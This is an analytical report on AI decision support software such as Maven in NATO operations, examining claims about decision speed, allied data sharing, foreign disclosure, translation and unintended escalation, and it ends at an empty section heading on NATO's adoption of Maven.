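# AI decision support in alliance operations: decision speed, coordination and the risk of unintended escalation

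## Decision support, alliance command and escalation: the background

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather and combine data, suggest options and help carry out decisions that people make. Armed forces run such systems mostly in headquarters, where staffs turn satellite images, radar tracks, intelligence reports and supply figures into orders. The best known is the Maven Smart System, from the US company Palantir. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by early 2026 every US combatant command (the top headquarters for a region, or for a field such as transport) had licences for it, and NATO has its own version. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war against Iran. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI tools helped their planners combine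 intelligence, rank targets and build strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons that attack together.

The case for using this software in an alliance rests on three claims: it speeds up decisions, it helps allies act together, and, when combined with unmanned systems (aircraft, vehicles and vessels with no crew aboard), it saves soldiers' lives.

Speed gets the most attention. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days, while humans still make the final decision on what to shoot. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) collected similar statements from several countries. According to the American statement, AI will help leaders make better decisions faster. According to an Australian warning, adversaries who embrace the technology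 will probably decide much sooner than before. The Russian writers quoted in the paper expect AI to remove the human factor from military decisions altogether. Vendors also emphasize speed. In *AI Decision Advantage in NATO*, written for the AI company Scale, Tadross and Long (2026) argue that the decisive question is speed, not just how much capability NATO fields.

*Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines four ways the software could help allies coordinate. It could maintain a common operating picture (a single shared display of where forces, threats and events are), support joint targeting, translate between languages, and speed up foreign disclosure, the process by which a state clears classified information for release to another state. The casualty claim rests on the simpler fact that a force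 does not lose a pilot when it loses a drone.

Critics mostly accept that the software is fast, but they object that a faster pace leaves people less time to check facts and work out what an opponent intends, so a conflict may escalate even though neither government wants it to. A separate CSET policy brief, on military AI in the United States and China, describes a dilemma in which leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty but, by relying on it, become uncertain about whether the AI has failed. Not everyone accepts the claim about coordination either. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that drone swarms and rapid data-sifting can speed up warfare while worsening the difficulties that allies already have in coordinating and deciding together.

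### Decision support and autonomous weapons

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support to the 1970s, when engineers wrote the rules by hand as elaborate decision trees. Developers now train much of the software on data instead, which lets it recognise a tank in a video feed or draft a briefing from multiple reports.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define the modern systems by six functions. The software brings many kinds of data into one knowledge base. It generates information to suit a particular user. An air defender, for instance, gets a list of threatening aircraft and the units able to intercept them. It lets users build their own displays, and it shares the knowledge base with others who have permission to see it. It connects directly to older military systems, so nobody has to retype coordinates. Finally, it automates some of the steps that follow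 a decision, such as formatting an order and sending it to the right unit.

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and engages targets itself once someone has activated it. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems could do a version of this in the 1980s, engaging incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if their operators switched that mode on. The operator of such a weapon decides whether to turn it on, whereas the user of a decision support system decides about the particular target or plan.

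In practice the line is thinner than the definitions suggest, because of the automation function. When an officer approves a target in Maven, the software passes the target data and the firing order to an artillery unit. One human approval then sits inside a largely automatic sequence, and a great deal depends on how much thought goes into it. Policy has followed the formal line all the same. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the main US rule on lethal autonomy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. (A course of action is one worked-out option for carrying out a military task.)

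### The decision cycle and tempo

The usual explanation of why speed should win comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who developed his ideas from fighter combat. Boyd described fighting as a repeated sequence of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which soldiers call the OODA loop or the decision cycle. For example, a headquarters observes when it receives a radar or satellite report of an armoured column near a border. It orients when the staff uses what it knows of the opponent to judge whether the column is on exercise or about to attack. The commander then chooses a course of action and units carry it out. Their movement changes the situation, and the sensors report the change. Wood and colleagues place decision support mainly in the first three steps, where it assembles a picture of the situation and then generates and ranks options.

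In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd advised commanders to operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, to get inside the adversary's decision cycle. Suppose one side completes a cycle in two hours and the other in six. By the time the slower side acts on what it saw at the start, the faster side has acted three times, so the slower side is responding to a situation that no longer exists. After a few rounds, its commanders cannot form an accurate picture of events.

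Tempo is the rate at which a force completes decision cycles and acts on them. *AJP-01*, NATO's joint doctrine, treats tempo as relative, so a force can also gain it by slowing its opponent down, through surprise or by disrupting the opponent's key capabilities. The doctrine advises that commanders must decide on incomplete information, and that acting quickly is often less risky than waiting for more.

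Boyd's followers qualify the case for speed. *Speed versus Quickness*, a commentary on Boyd, describes a hypothetical side whose cycle is inherently faster but which moves in the wrong direction, to its opponent's advantage. The opponent has the initiative because it interpreted the situation better. On this reading, orientation is by far the most important step, and software that speeds up data collection and the issuing of orders without improving the judgement in between may help less than its users expect. Grant Hammond's introduction to Boyd adds that rapidity includes knowing when to slow down.

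Boyd's own statement of the goal raises a harder problem. He wanted to confuse the adversary so much that he would "over and under react". An enemy's overreaction can help a pilot in a dogfight, but it is what a government must avoid when trying to keep a border incident from becoming a war. Advocates and critics are therefore largely describing the same mechanism in different settings.

### How NATO decides

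Boyd's loop describes a single commander. NATO has 32 member governments and takes every decision by consensus, without votes, in the North Atlantic Council and all the committees below it. The Council, in which each member has a representative, is the alliance's main political decision-making body.

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI, 2024) describes how this works day to day. The international staff, the Secretary General or a member government puts forward a proposal. National delegations, committees and capitals discuss it, look for objections and trade compromises, and settle most matters before they reach the Council. If representatives cannot give their governments' positions at the table, the chair may circulate the text under a "silence procedure", under which it passes unless a government objects in writing before a deadline. An objection normally sends the text back to committee,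 and the Secretary General cannot overrule any government.

The silence procedure lets a government accept a decision it would not have voted for. Greece did so in 1999, when polls showed that 95 percent of its public opposed NATO's intervention in Kosovo. The Greek government did not object, and the air campaign went ahead. Greece stayed out of the combat missions, since joining a consensus does not oblige a member to take part.

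Below the political level, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe runs all NATO operations from a headquarters near Mons in Belgium. The commander is by tradition an American officer who also heads US European Command. He answers to the Military Committee, which works under the Council's authority, according to NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)*. Three joint force commands, at Brunssum, Naples and Norfolk in Virginia, can each run a major operation. Nordic Defence Sector's *Europe Takes on a Greater Role in NATO Leadership* reports that the allies have agreed that Europeans will lead all three, while the United States keeps the supreme commander's post.

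These commanders have no army of their own. NATO owns a few specialised assets, such as surveillance aircraft, and otherwise depends on what its members volunteer. According to NATO's *Troop contributions*, national capitals make the final decision on each contribution and may attach caveats, which are limits on what their forces may do. National law also affects these decisions. FOI notes that German law requires a simple parliamentary majority, and Hungarian law a two-thirds majority, for operations outside NATO territory that do not fall under Article 5, the treaty's collective defence clause.

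A state that hands over a unit to NATO keeps what the alliance's doctrine calls full command, the authority over every aspect of the unit's operations and administration. The NATO commander normally receives operational command or operational control. Operational control is the authority to direct the unit in specific missions, usually within limits of function, time or place. Within those limits, the commander can give orders without seeking approval from the 32 member governments. An allied headquarters can therefore decide some matters quickly, such as moving an air defence battery it already controls, but has to wait for governments on others, such as starting a new operation.

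### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is the growth of a conflict in intensity or scope. *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), describes the traditional image of a ladder, on which each rung marks a new threshold of violence. It adds sideways steps into new places or domains, for example from the sea into cyberspace. According to the paper, escalation also reinforces itself, because not losing becomes a goal in its own right once a crisis has begun.

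Analysts sort escalation by what the actor meant to do. In *Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Morgan, Mueller and colleagues (2008) examined cases from the First World War to Somalia in the early 1990s. According to the summary printed in Small Wars Journal, they urged leaders to understand and dampen the mechanisms of deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation.

In deliberate escalation, leaders choose to enlarge the conflict. For example, a government whose ports are blockaded might order a strike on the blockading fleet's home base, knowing that this will widen the war but hoping it will force a settlement.

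Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate act crosses a line that the actor did not know the opponent had drawn. For example, an air force might destroy a radar station that it regards as an ordinary air defence target. If the opponent also relies on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack, it might mistake the loss for the start of one and put its missiles on alert.

Accidental escalation starts with an event that no leader ordered. For example, a drone whose navigation has failed might cross a border and hit a barracks, and the neighbouring state might shell the launch site in reply. Unintended escalation means either accidental or inadvertent escalation.

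The two kinds of unintended escalation call for different remedies. Better maintenance or a second look at the data might have stopped the drone. In the radar case, every instrument could have worked perfectly and every coordinate could have been right, because the problem was that the attackers did not know how the other side would see the strike. AI is weakest on questions like this. Probasco and colleagues distinguish predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. They list "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty nobody can fully eliminate. CSET's policy brief therefore recommends leaving the interpretation of an adversary's intent to human judgement.

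### From a faster staff to a better outcome

Advocates of AI decision support argue that when software shortens a staff task, the headquarters completes its decision cycle sooner, so the alliance decides sooner, acts before the opponent can respond and achieves a better outcome. Evidence for one of these steps does not establish the next.

Making staff work much faster can have a limited effect on total decision time if government approval takes up most of it. In an invented example, a decision takes 40 hours, 10 for the staff to prepare options and 30 for governments to approve one. Software that makes the staff ten times faster cuts their share to one hour and the total to 31 hours, a saving of 22.5 percent. In general, if a task takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of the old one. Here *p* is one quarter, so even instantaneous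 staff work would save only a quarter of the time. The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that nothing else changes. Governments that receive clearer options might approve them sooner, or might take longer because they have more options to argue about.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco favour wider use of the software, but warn that artillery units that find and engage targets faster will quickly run out of ammunition unless the army also speeds up resupply.

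At the political level, the delay depends on what governments have to agree on, and a principle can be quicker to settle than specific measures. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, NATO invoked Article 5 within 24 hours, without AI decision support. The Council took about three more weeks, until October 4, to agree on eight measures to help the United States, which included sending radar aircraft to patrol American airspace.

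An early decision may also be a bad one. *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, cautions that adopting AI will not automatically give NATO faster and better decisions, and that carelessly applied systems could add to the confusion of war. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, expects AI to raise tempo and multiply the available courses of action, but warns against relying too heavily on what can be counted.

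The casualty claim depends instead on whether unmanned systems replace soldiers in dangerous positions, because a headquarters could make decisions twice as fast without moving any soldiers out of range.

Critics also need to support each step of their argument. A faster tempo can cause a war that nobody wants only if the time is saved on checking rather than clerical work, an error or misreading gets through, the opponent sees the resulting act as more threatening than intended, and neither government manages to stop and ask for clarification before it responds.

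## How decision support shortens the decision cycle

AI decision support saves time mainly on gathering, copying and formatting information, and on drafting options. People still have to confirm what a sensor has found, choose a response and approve it. How much sooner a headquarters acts therefore depends on how much time it was spending on clerical work.

### One target, from video to strike

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher, and a US headquarters has to decide whether to strike it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions (ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface), each of which removes a different part of the staff's work.

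The software first stores the video alongside satellite images, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly units. At US Central Command, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Analysts used to consult separate systems, sometimes by collecting printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimated that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The software now gathers the data, but people still have to decide which sources to connect and how to organise them. Major Jeffrey Wilson, an analyst with the US Army's V Corps, told Blanco (2026), in *The Brain of the Battlefield*, that tools without properly defined inputs and instructions may give inconsistent or unusable results.

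The software then generates information from the data. An image-recognition model draws a yellow box around the launcher, so analysts do not have to search hours of footage of empty woodland for it. Part of the gain is coverage rather than time, because much of the footage from Iraq and Afghanistan went unwatched. An analyst still has to confirm that the object is a launcher. The model's confidence score is a poor substitute for this check because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note, such models can assign high confidence to a wrong label.

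Next, the officer who coordinates strikes can use the enabling function to set up a screen that compares nearby aircraft and artillery by time to strike, distance and fuel. Staff no longer have to build slides to show this, and several headquarters under three- and four-star generals already brief directly from Maven. The officer still has to judge whether the strike is lawful, whether it might kill civilians and whether destroying the launcher justifies using the missile.

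After the officer approves the strike, the automating function types out the order for the staff, but people still have to study the drone footage to see whether the strike worked.

Sharing and interfacing support all of these steps. Without a shared database, headquarters keep their own copies of the target list in spreadsheets, and the copies stop matching. If staff move a building from the target list to the no-strike list because of new information, a crew working from an old copy may bomb it. With a shared list, staff don't have to reconcile versions, but somebody still has to enter the correction, and a mistaken entry reaches everyone at once. Interfacing saves staff from moving data between systems by hand. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff previously needed eight or nine systems to take a target from detection to strike.

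The time that decision support saves is harder to establish. CSIS cites an unnamed US intelligence official who said that image recognition increased targeting speed tenfold and large language models increased it a further fivefold, but CSIS gives no times to check either figure against.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven is that about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco (2024) described the comparison in *Building the Tech Coalition* after interviewing members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors. The corps had developed its version of Maven through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. The first trial, in August 2020, did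 not go especially well. Developers then revised the software in 90-day cycles, and soldiers tested each version.

This comparison measures staff numbers. Probasco writes that the corps matched the "performance" of the 2003 targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in US military history, but gives no times, error rates or battlefield results for either group. A hundredfold cut in staff may not increase speed. If 2,000 people could finish a set of targets in six hours by dividing up the work, and 20 people with Maven also need six hours, the commander gets the targets no sooner. The army still gains a lot, because it can use the other 1,980 people elsewhere and a small headquarters is easier to move and hide. The 2003 cell also worked in a war, while the corps worked in exercises.

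Later writers have drawn stronger conclusions from the figure than it supports. Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025) cite it in *Modernizing Military Decision-Making* as validation that technology can raise efficiency without sacrificing effectiveness. They work at US European Command, which uses Maven. But CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises, so the figure may understate what a small team can do now.

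Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The Air Force's timed experiments

The US Air Force has run timed comparisons of people and software in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). They use a model that divides command and control into 52 separate decisions. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, 13 of these belong to battle management, the direction of forces during an operation, and each feeds into the next. For example, a crew decides whether an object should become a target, then which available weapon suits it best, and then what else the attack needs. In each DASH, software teams have about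 two weeks to build tools for one such decision. After the first DASH, in 2025, the Air Force reported that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

DASH-2, in summer 2025, dealt with the choice of weapon. Six companies and one military team watched crews at work, built their tools, and then compared crews who had the tools with crews who did not. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the programme's team, said that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference, which is the ratio of options produced per minute. The wait for a set of options fell by a factor of about 120.

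Some of the machine's options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of the machine proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that cloud would interfere with it. Such an error is easy to miss because the same weapon might be an excellent choice on a clear day. Claude blamed the errors on the short development time and expected later versions to allow for such factors.

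The Air Force's official account was more favourable. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as the human crews. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The two accounts are compatible, since human crews also propose plans that would fail. The DASH-2 figures show a large gain in speed, but the software's effect on quality is unclear because neither account gives the human error rate.

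The gain in speed also shrinks once somebody has to check the options. If an officer needs one minute to check each option, the human crew's three take 19 minutes to produce and check, while the machine's ten take just over ten minutes, so the machine is less than twice as fast. If the officer checks only the machine's three top-ranked options, the machine is about six times as fast, but the officer will miss any good plan ranked lower. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. With about 300 solutions per problem, a crew would have to rely on the ranking.

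In September 2025, DASH-3 moved on to full courses of action and included Canadian and British operators alongside Americans. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled navy ship that was adrift. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 percent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, described the machines as "up to 90% faster", though going from 19 minutes to one would be a cut of about 95 percent.

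In this experiment, the best software was both faster and more accurate than the people. Ohlund discussed several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training, combined air operations with other fields such as electronic warfare, and put the crews under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The Air Force also replaced its classified networks and weapons data with unclassified approximations, which were unfamiliar to the operators, so that companies could take part without months of security checks.

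The people and the software both received about 20 pages of briefing material. The people often forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, while the best software retained all of it. But the company behind the 97 percent tool had first done a good deal of work to standardise the data, adjust the spreadsheets and translate the written guidance into a form its software could use. The tool's time of less than a minute excludes this preparation, which staff would have to do before or during a real crisis.

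The 97 percent score is also for only one of several tools, and the published results omit the others' scores. A headquarters that bought an average tool might do much worse. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

These caveats affect the quality comparison more than the speed comparison. Experienced crews on familiar problems would probably do better than 48 percent, but they probably couldn't write a full course of action in under a minute. DASH-3 was also a weak test of whether the tools still made the kind of error Claude had described, because the simulation could not fully represent weather. The organisers introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, so someone still had to complete them.

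In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools for the first time, in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what action to take against a target, another ranked the available means, and a third added the supporting forces, according to *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a week earlier one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six.

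This gain of five or six times is far below the 400-fold figure from DASH-2, but it is probably a better guide to everyday use because it covers the whole job and the people doing it. It is still one officer's estimate, and the data were still being analysed when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The crew had also had an extra week of practice, and the developers had been improving the tools throughout. The official account of the latest DASH, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no times or error rates, though in it Henley describes software that recorded each trial with and without the companies' tools.

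### From one fast step to the whole cycle

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. For a whole cycle of length *T*, the formula for a partly accelerated decision gives

new time = *T*(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

In an illustrative cycle of 120 minutes, drafting options takes 19 minutes, as it did for the crews in DASH-3. Then *p*, the accelerated share, is 19/120, or about 0.158. Cutting the drafting time by 90 percent makes that step ten times faster, so *s* is 10. The new cycle time is 120 × (1 − 0.158 + 0.0158), or about 103 minutes, which saves the headquarters 17 minutes, or 14 percent. A tool that drafted options instantly would save only about two minutes more. If the staff spent ten extra minutes checking a longer list of options, the saving would fall from 17 minutes to about seven, or 6 percent of the original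 cycle.

To halve the 120 minutes with tools that work ten times faster, the headquarters would need to use them on steps that take 67 minutes in total. The Air Force's plan to build a separate tool for each decision therefore makes sense. By the same formula, if the crew handled its taskings one after another, the fivefold gain that Sochia estimated was possible only if the software accelerated at least 80 percent of the work. That is plausible in a simulation built around the steps that the companies had automated. In a real headquarters, staff may spend more of the time waiting for people elsewhere. Ohlund pointed out that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and has to prepare the options for a general.

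### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The same reasoning applies to the timetable of a real air campaign. The air tasking order sets out what every aircraft in an operation will do during a given 24 hours, including its target, call sign, radio frequencies and refuelling times. The US Air Force writes these orders in 21 air operations centres. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center*, hundreds or even thousands of personnel use the centres' programs to identify targets, create the orders and assess the results.

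Preparing one day's air tasking order takes 72 hours. Staff work on several days' orders at once, so aircraft still fly every day, but a commander who issues new guidance waits three or four days for the resulting strikes. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and a 2024 Air Force manual retains it. *Beyond Targeting* gives a first-hand account of how it repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 2016, Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted another general, Thomas Deale, calling the 72-hour method "archaic".

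The delay arises because planners must choose a weapon for each target, an aircraft that can carry it and a crew who can use it. The aircraft may also need escorts, jamming support and a tanker, and the tanker may already have another task at that hour. A change to one mission can therefore force changes to many others. The table lists the stages before the flying day begins, with the opportunities that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see for software.

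| Stage | Hours before flying starts | What the staff produce | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Priorities for the air campaign | Outside the scope of their study |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | A ranked list of targets | Keep one current list in place of separate spreadsheets |
| Weaponeering | 48 to 18, together with allocation | A suitable weapon and aircraft for each target | Gather the data, while experienced planners make the choice |
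| Allocation | 48 to 18, together with weaponeering | A schedule for all aircraft, weapons and support | Draft the schedule in minutes |
| Order production | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order and related instructions | Fill in the details and write the documents for review |

The three periods from target development to order production total 60 hours, but they overlap, so they take 48. Even if software eliminated this work, 24 hours would remain, 12 for the initial guidance and 12 between the finished order and the first flights. The realistic saving is smaller. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that allocation, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, might take only a few, including review. If "a few" means three, and no other stage holds up the schedule, the cycle would shorten by 9 to 15 hours, or 13 to 21 percent. They also expect savings in target development and order production, but do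 not estimate how many hours. These are projections, since the complete system they describe does not exist.

Software might help commanders more by making late changes possible. The staff fix the target list 36 hours before flying starts. After that, a few aircraft on alert can handle unexpected targets, but not several dozen known targets that a commander decides to hit the next day. People can rarely work out all the resulting changes to crews, weapons and tankers in time. A scheduling program could do so quickly and show planners which existing missions they would have to give up. The full cycle might still take 72 hours, but the commander would no longer have to wait that long for an urgent change.

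Delivery companies such as UPS and FedEx already solve scheduling problems of this kind every day, although they do not operate under attack. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco therefore conclude that the main obstacle is getting access to data rather than writing software. Delivery companies know where their vehicles, parcels and drivers are. The US military has good live data on the location of its units, but much of the detail an air planner needs is in the spreadsheets and slides of individual squadrons.

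Suppose a target requires four long-range missiles of a type that only specially qualified pilots may use. The software finds a squadron with two available aircraft, each able to carry two missiles, and two available pilots. Unless the database includes the pilots' current qualifications, somebody has to ask the squadron. Getting an answer may take an hour, even though the allocation software runs in seconds.

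Artillery has a similar problem. Gun and rocket units report their ammunition stocks and expected needs up to 72 hours ahead, but these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Software could turn them into a delivery plan within minutes, but if the stock figures were wrong, trucks would be sent to the wrong place sooner. DASH-2 suggested a similar limitation. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, industry experts and senior officers stressed that AI needs a lot of data and technical and human support before it works.

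Units keep data to themselves because they understandably worry that outsiders will misread it, overlook its limits or find mistakes in it. Orders from above have had limited success. The Pentagon's main strategy review called for better data sharing about 20 years ago. Since then the military has made significant progress with intelligence and unit locations, but little with ammunition, spare parts and crew qualifications. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth again ordered the services to open up their data, this time specifically for use by AI.

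Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless the military also changes who decides, who validates the information and how people oversee the result. Finishing an air tasking order in 40 hours brings little benefit if the officer who signs it is unavailable until hour 60.

### Decisions with hundreds of conditions

The experiments and the air tasking cycle mostly concern strikes, which are simple compared with commanders' largest decisions. Quinn and colleagues explain that a strike has a handful of preconditions, such as keeping track of the target, legal approval and a suitable weapon. Committing a reserve force or launching an amphibious landing can involve hundreds of conditions that depend on one another. A mistake also has more serious consequences, because the choice affects supplies and other commanders' decisions.

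European Command has digitised its decision support matrix, a planning tool that sets out the conditions for such decisions in "if, and, then" form. For example, if enemy landing ships leave port and airborne troops gather at their airfields, then the commander must decide whether to send reinforcements. In mid-2024, officers tracked these conditions by hand in PowerPoint. The command has since brought more than 150 live data sources into Maven and linked the matrix to current information. Quinn and colleagues, writing in April 2025, say that automating this and other reports could save hundreds of hours of staff work a week, but they do not report how much sooner any decision was made.

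Software cannot shorten every delay in a large operation. In the paper's example, the Normandy landings of June 1944 required suitable tides, cloud and moonlight, as well as enough landing craft and fuel. With a digital matrix, General Eisenhower could have learned sooner when those conditions were met, but he would still have had to wait for the weather.

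## How allies share one picture of the battlefield

The delays in air planning arise inside one country's armed forces, where a general can order a squadron to share its spreadsheet. In an alliance, the missing data may belong to another government, and nobody can order that government to share it.

In May 2026, British and French troops on exercise in southern Estonia carried military phones with digital maps. According to AsiaOne's *For NATO's new data sharing system the biggest hurdle is politics* (2026), an Associated Press report, each country's maps showed only its own positions. Without each other's positions or the data from a nearby Estonian radar, the two forces could not easily work out who was best placed to bring down an incoming drone.

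CSET's *Coalition Operations* finds that decision support can help close gaps like this, and Maven already does so to some extent. But the study concludes that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic.

### Building a common operating picture

When two countries' networks do not connect, soldiers transfer information between them manually. Major Ben Schiff, a US Army officer working on the problem, described an exercise in which American soldiers photographed their map screens and posted the pictures in a group chat. Italian forces had the same phones and software, but the two armies could not exchange positions because each side's data stayed in its own system. A photograph goes out of date as soon as a unit moves, and somebody has to retype the positions before another system can use them.

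Maven replaces the photographs with a continuous feed. It first has to connect to the systems that hold the data. Colonel Arnel David, the US officer who directs NATO's Maven team, said in June 2026 that the team had integrated 15 systems in less than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). (AFCEA is an association for people who work in military communications.)

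The software then has to put the reports into one format and work out which describe the same object. Suppose a Polish drone reports an armoured column and, two minutes later, a German aircraft reports one a kilometre further along the road. A column driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in two minutes, so the map should probably show one column. If it shows two, a commander may think the enemy is twice as strong as it is, or two allies may attack the same vehicles.

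Users can add other companies' tools to their own displays while drawing on the same data, as Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) explains.

They do not necessarily see all of that data, however. Permissions vary, so a "common" picture can differ from one officer to the next. If the United States has found a missile launcher through a sensitive source and has not released the report, a Latvian officer's map shows empty forest at that spot. The officer cannot tell whether nobody has found anything there or somebody is withholding a report. The group chat had the same problem, but a detailed live map looks more complete than a few photographs, so people may trust it more than they should.

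Ukraine provides the clearest example of the benefit. Its DELTA system puts radar and other sensor data on one digital map for forces at every level. Schiff, who spent several months there, described a day when many more Russian missiles than usual got through the air defences. In less than an hour, Ukrainian engineers found from DELTA's data that the Russians had changed the altitude from which the missiles dived, and Ukraine moved its air defences in response. But Ukraine, as a single country, could decide alone to declassify what it knew about Russian positions so that more of its forces could use the map.

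### Clearing information for foreign disclosure

Before a US intelligence report goes to an ally, a foreign disclosure officer has to check it against the disclosure rules. The officer checks what category of information the report contains, whether the receiving country may have it, and whether any sentence would reveal how the United States got the information. The officer may then cut those sentences and approve the rest.

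Byman (2025), in a paper for CSIS, describes an American system that puts security ahead of sharing. The procedures are complex, agencies apply different standards, and officers risk harsh penalties, so officers often mark a report NOFORN, meaning that no foreigner may see it, even when it does not involve highly sensitive sources.

CSET thinks the software could help manage this complicated guidance. If Romania asked for a report on a Russian radar, a tool could find the rules that apply, highlight sentences that might reveal a source and draft a version without them. The officer would then review a draft instead of starting from the rulebook.

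Software can also enforce a country's conditions on data after release. In AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the head of AI in NATO's Maven team, gave the example of a country that gives NATO a commercial satellite image marked "not for targeting". In Maven, a metadata tag keeps the image out of the targeting screens, so staff don't have to remember the restriction and can't use the image there by mistake. The system binds the tag to the image cryptographically, and the restriction travels with the image between systems. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that the software complies with STANAG 4774 and 4778, the alliance's standards for such labels.

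The state that owns the information still decides whether to release it. If officers risk punishment for releasing too much but seldom for releasing too little, they have the same reason to refuse even when a program has drafted the release.

Strict enforcement of labels might even reduce sharing in some cases. In *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026), a NATO official says that members currently share commercial data through exceptions and workarounds. A person can make an exception when a label is plainly overcautious, but software that applies labels automatically will not allow one unless its developers include a way to request it.

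AI-written summaries are harder to label than single reports. Suppose a model combines three reports, one cleared by its owner for all 32 members, another for nine of them, and the last for only the United States and Britain. If a summary may go only to countries cleared to see all three reports, at most two members can read it. A human author could remove the sentences based on the most restricted report. To do the same, the software would have to record the source of each statement, which is difficult when one sentence draws on all three reports. Lubecke acknowledges that running large language models on large datasets without a proper framework could compromise nations' control of their information.

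### Translating between languages

Multinational headquarters usually work in one shared language, often English, and rely on interpreters or bilingual liaison officers when that isn't enough. CSET notes that language barriers have, at worst, contributed to near-fatal incidents in the field. An interpreter can handle only one conversation at a time and may be asleep when an urgent message arrives. Software can translate messages as they come in, at any hour, and can let an officer search reports in a language he or she does not read.

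The most dangerous translation errors are those that still read fluently. If a translation drops a "not", the reader may notice nothing wrong, whereas a garbled sentence would prompt them to ask what it means. The people who depend most on the translation are also the least able to spot such a mistake. For an order to fire, a unit could reduce the risk by translating its understanding back and asking the sender to confirm it, though this would use up some of the time saved.

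An order can be translated correctly and still be misunderstood, because armies give ordinary verbs technical meanings. To "neutralise" an artillery battery, for example, usually means to stop it from interfering for a while. A gunner who understands the order as "destroy" may use far more ammunition than the commander intended. To avoid this, both translation software and its users need the agreed military vocabulary.

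### How NATO adopted Maven

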